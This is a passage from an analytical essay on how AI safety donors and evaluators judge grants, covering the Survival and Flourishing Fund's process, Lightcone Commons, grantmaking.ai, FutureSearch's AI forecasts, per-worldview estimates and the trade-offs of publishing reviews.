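Members can also gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose Ben's second choice is a video channel that Ana does not value. If both are honest, they split the auditors' $100,000, Ana gives her remaining $50,000 to the fellowship, and Ben gives his to the videos. If Ben pretends not to care about the auditors, Ana pays for them alone and Ben gives his whole $100,000 to the videos. Mowshowitz thinks such tricks would be obvious to the other members, and says the fund shuts out people who try them. That protection depends on members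 knowing one another's views well, which also makes them less independent.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve members, three of whom chose to stay anonymous, working for one funder, Jaan Tallinn, in three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom). In 2026 more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, and the fund expected each member to work about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application if no time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz reported that the process was "clearly breaking down".

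Lightcone Commons offers a version of this method to any large donor. For its first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors put in as much. Lightcone Commons founder Oliver Habryka suggests that donors who don't yet trust any of the evaluators spend about 10 hours reading their work, and that donors who want to pick projects directly spend about 50 hours. According to Lightcone Commons, donors who join should have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the round. Evaluators decide who sees their evaluations, so the public can't read most of the reasoning. The evaluators include two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Habryka himself, and Caleb Parikh, who runs two of the funds that contribute money.

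The platform's website says there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad, and even fewer that are hard to game. The platform therefore relies on the evaluators' reputations, which are also a proxy.

### An open database with named reviewers

In 2023 GiveWiki ranked AI safety projects by the support they had received from donors, giving some donors more influence than others. Its top 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, so the best scored only 15% higher than the 22nd. GiveWiki found this plausible because a large gap would be suspicious in such an uncertain field. But in the Center for AI Safety's models, some programmes come out thousands of times better than others. GiveWiki's scores may be close more because of the scoring method than because the projects are similar, since a count of endorsements can hardly show that one project is a hundred times better than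 another.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a larger database that would combine features of Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Each organisation, project or independent researcher would get a public profile listing its funding needs, and experienced reviewers would publish their top picks with explanations. Brooks hopes that a stranger with $500,000 to give could quickly find 15 projects that several trusted people think are excellent and that still need money.

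The first test was a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) lists three reviewers: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, which assessed AI Safety Camp; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, who scored the YouTube channels. Former MATS fellows may well have applied, but anyone can look up Kidd's connection to them and compare it with the decisions.

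Small grants are expensive to judge relative to their size. At $100 an hour, ten hours of review would cost a fifth of a $5,000 grant but only 2% of a $50,000 one. The organisers spread some of the work by setting aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the best comments to give away as they chose. This resembles the trial Peter Slattery suggested for finding grantmakers whom funders had missed.

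A commenter warned that reviewers might follow the first opinions posted or defer to well-known names, and proposed collecting everyone's views privately before the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. That makes it hard to treat agreement among the reviewers as independent support.

The organisers planned to make all decisions by 28 July, but by early December neither they nor Manifund seemed to have published an overall account of what the round had funded or achieved. Other funders can use the applications the round gathered. Lightcone Commons, for example, imported recent ones into its own first round. Grantees promised brief public updates every quarter, and these could eventually show which reviewers had chosen well, at least by the grantees' own accounts.

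### Machine forecasts of what a grant will achieve

FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts for many AI safety projects in the summer of 2026. For each project, the tool estimated the probability of a specific outcome, usually by the end of 2028, if a donor gave nothing and if the donor gave various amounts. A donor can subtract one probability from another to estimate the effect of the money. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, the forecasts account for other funders changing their plans in response.

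The wording of the forecasting question matters. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, points out that a donation is evidence of success, because donors pick projects they expect to succeed. Suppose strong teams succeed 60% of the time without a grant and 65% with one, while weak teams succeed 20% and 25% of the time. If a donor funds only strong teams, 65% of funded projects succeed and 20% of the others do. A forecaster who compared the two groups would conclude that a grant adds 45 percentage points to the chance of success, when it adds 5.

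Choosing the outcome is harder. Transluce makes tools for analysing records of what AI models do. FutureSearch's question about Transluce requires two organisations to name the tools publicly in an official evaluation after 1 August 2026. FutureSearch notes that many AI companies and government institutes already use the tools privately. They tend to name outside testers such as METR, but not the makers of the software they use.

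Suppose six organisations would use the tools without a grant and nine would use them with one. The table gives the chance, in each case, that at least two of those organisations name the tools in public.

| Chance that each user names the tools | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The grant brings in three more users either way, but it appears to add about 11 percentage points if users are fairly open and less than one if they are secretive. A donor comparing Transluce with a group whose users like to be open would be comparing how open the users are. For example, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has adopted a data format from the EvalEval Coalition. A shared format is useful only if people know who uses it, so its users are more naturally public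 about adopting it than a company is about a tool it runs internally.

Other questions leave out even more. The question about AI Safety Camp excludes hiring, so it leaves out the new researchers Holton and Yagudin counted. The question about the AI Futures Project excludes citations of *AI 2027*, the group's best-known work, because *AI 2027* came out before August 2026.

Questions this strict are easy to settle, and they stop anyone from declaring success after the fact. An evaluator could keep both advantages and still count private use if a trusted person asked AI companies in confidence what they use and published only the total.

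### Separate estimates for each worldview

Neel Nanda has suggested making a separate estimate for each worldview. Suppose one worldview expects human-level AI within three years and sees AI systems that deceive their developers as the main danger. The other expects slower progress, which gives governments time to act. The microdoom figures in this table are invented.

| Project | Microdooms averted per $1 million, fast worldview | Microdooms averted per $1 million, slow worldview |
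|---|---|---|
| Research on monitoring AI agents | 4 | 1 |
| Campaign for an audit law | −1 | 6 |
| Fellowship for new researchers | 1 | 5 |

The campaign does harm in the fast worldview because that worldview assumes the law would slow down careful companies while less careful ones caught up. A donor who gives each worldview a 50% chance should choose the fellowship, which averts 3 microdooms on average compared with 2.5 for each of the others, even though it isn't the best choice in either worldview. The campaign is best if the donor thinks the fast worldview is less than 33% likely, and the research is best above 57%. To use the table, donors only need a rough idea of which range their probability falls into.

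This design makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two readers can disagree about timelines and still agree that the campaign would do harm if AI arrived within three years. An evaluator could also ask people who hold each worldview to fill in its column, and publish criticism from people who hold the other.

The work grows quickly, however, because five yes-or-no assumptions produce 32 possible worldviews, and the evaluator would have to choose a few that cover most donors. Every estimate for a given worldview would still be a judgement, and an expert on that worldview is likely to have friends whose projects it favours. The closest working example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three tracks, in which people with different priorities make separate recommendations, but they state their preferences rather than estimates of risk.

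### How much of the analysis AI could do

Checking facts takes up much of human reviewers' limited time, and AI systems already do it well. In preparing its forecasts, FutureSearch found that Timaeus, which was still listed as seeking money, had merged into Resolution, the large new organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and that a researcher listed as having received nothing had raised about $52,000 elsewhere. ControlAI claimed the support of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers, but FutureSearch counted only 120 to 130 in total who met its rules. Donors need facts like these to judge whether a project has room for more funding. Mowshowitz also found that AI tools helped a lot in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and that improvements made during the round brought big gains.

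AI may also be better than people at forecasting. One of the experts who commented on Chen's questions for AI safety funders called AI systems "superhuman at forecasting" and suggested using them to predict whether Anthropic's value would crash. Claude put the chance of a crash in the leading AI companies' value or revenue at 10%, though the commenter who quoted it would have guessed higher. It will be clear within two years whether a crash happened, but nobody will be able to observe how many microdooms a fellowship averts. A good forecasting record would therefore be only indirect evidence that an AI's estimate of that number was right.

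Human reviewers at least make different mistakes from one another. FutureSearch lowered its estimates for many of the projects because official bodies seldom credit outside groups. If it has misjudged how often they do, all those estimates are wrong in the same direction. An evaluator could ask AI models from several companies, but the models have learned from much the same text, and the companies have a stake in the answers. An evaluator who asked Claude about a campaign to regulate Anthropic would have to check whether its answer was even-handed, for example by asking it about the same campaign aimed at a rival.

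The public record limits AI evaluators more than the models' ability does. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, and Manifund shows 331 grants worth $5.1 million made by 22 people it gave budgets to. An AI could read all of this in minutes, but the records include few of the projects that funders rejected. Public reports may also omit funders' doubts about the grants they did make, as Giving What We Can found in 2023 when it compared Longview's private reasoning with the fund's public reports. An AI trained to predict which projects get funded would learn funders' preferences and mistakes.

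Brooks expects AI agents to do much of the gathering and sorting of information within a year or two, and to help with evaluation. Brooks also thinks the main obstacle is a lack of organised data. Evaluators could ease it now by recording why they rejected projects and what they expected from the ones they funded.

### Whether to publish

A bad review can seriously harm a small organisation. Someone asking for $30,000 may have no other funder, and reviewers make mistakes, as Sempere did in an earlier review of grants. When a commenter asked about the downsides of grantmaking.ai, Brooks listed careless reviews that send money to harmful projects, public criticism that hurts people, and applicants who chase popularity. The team had not decided how to handle negative comments, but was considering showing them only to verified funders. That would protect applicants, but the public would see the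 praise without the criticism.

Some work also depends on discretion. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants worth $12.2 million from January 2022 to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. Publicity is especially risky in politics. Leicht's *The Flood* argues that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" into AI policy provokes opponents and can put candidates off the subject entirely. A published ranking of lobbying groups could make funding both narrower and more visible, by sending donors to the same few groups and giving opponents a list of targets.

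Few donors may act on the reviews, as Claire Zabel warned, and large funders have their own staff. Even for the wealthy donors on Lightcone Commons, Habryka's 10 hours of reading is a lot to ask. If a person giving $500 values their time at $50 an hour, the reading would cost them as much as the gift.

The number of donors who might read published reviews is growing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked as much as $40 billion a year in future giving to two AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Mowshowitz expects many of the new donors to be busy people who know little about grantmaking. Without help, he thinks, they will choose safe and familiar projects, give through cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes, or wait years before giving much. He also expects wise donors to worry about losing normal friendships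 and honest conversations once people know they have money to give. They could read a published review without telling anyone they have that money.

Small donors can also matter where large funders can't give. In September 2026 Scott Alexander urged readers of Astral Codex Ten to give to AI safety, noting that some partisan groups and candidates can't take certain kinds of institutional money. He had no good list of them. Large funders are unlikely to make one, because they could not give to the groups on it.

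Publication also improves the analysis. Robert Miles and Michaël Trazzi could correct the viewer-minute study only because its figures were public. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* notes that GiveWell "learned in public" in its early years and suggests that Manifund could try the same.

An evaluator can reduce the harm and keep these benefits. It can show each organisation a draft and publish the organisation's reply. It can state how many reviews it has withheld and how much money they cover, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. It can also start with groups that ask the public for money, such as the six that Nottingham found. Members of the public who are asked to donate have a good claim to know what an independent reviewer thinks, while the people running a confidential policy project with one private funder can reasonably ask to be left out.
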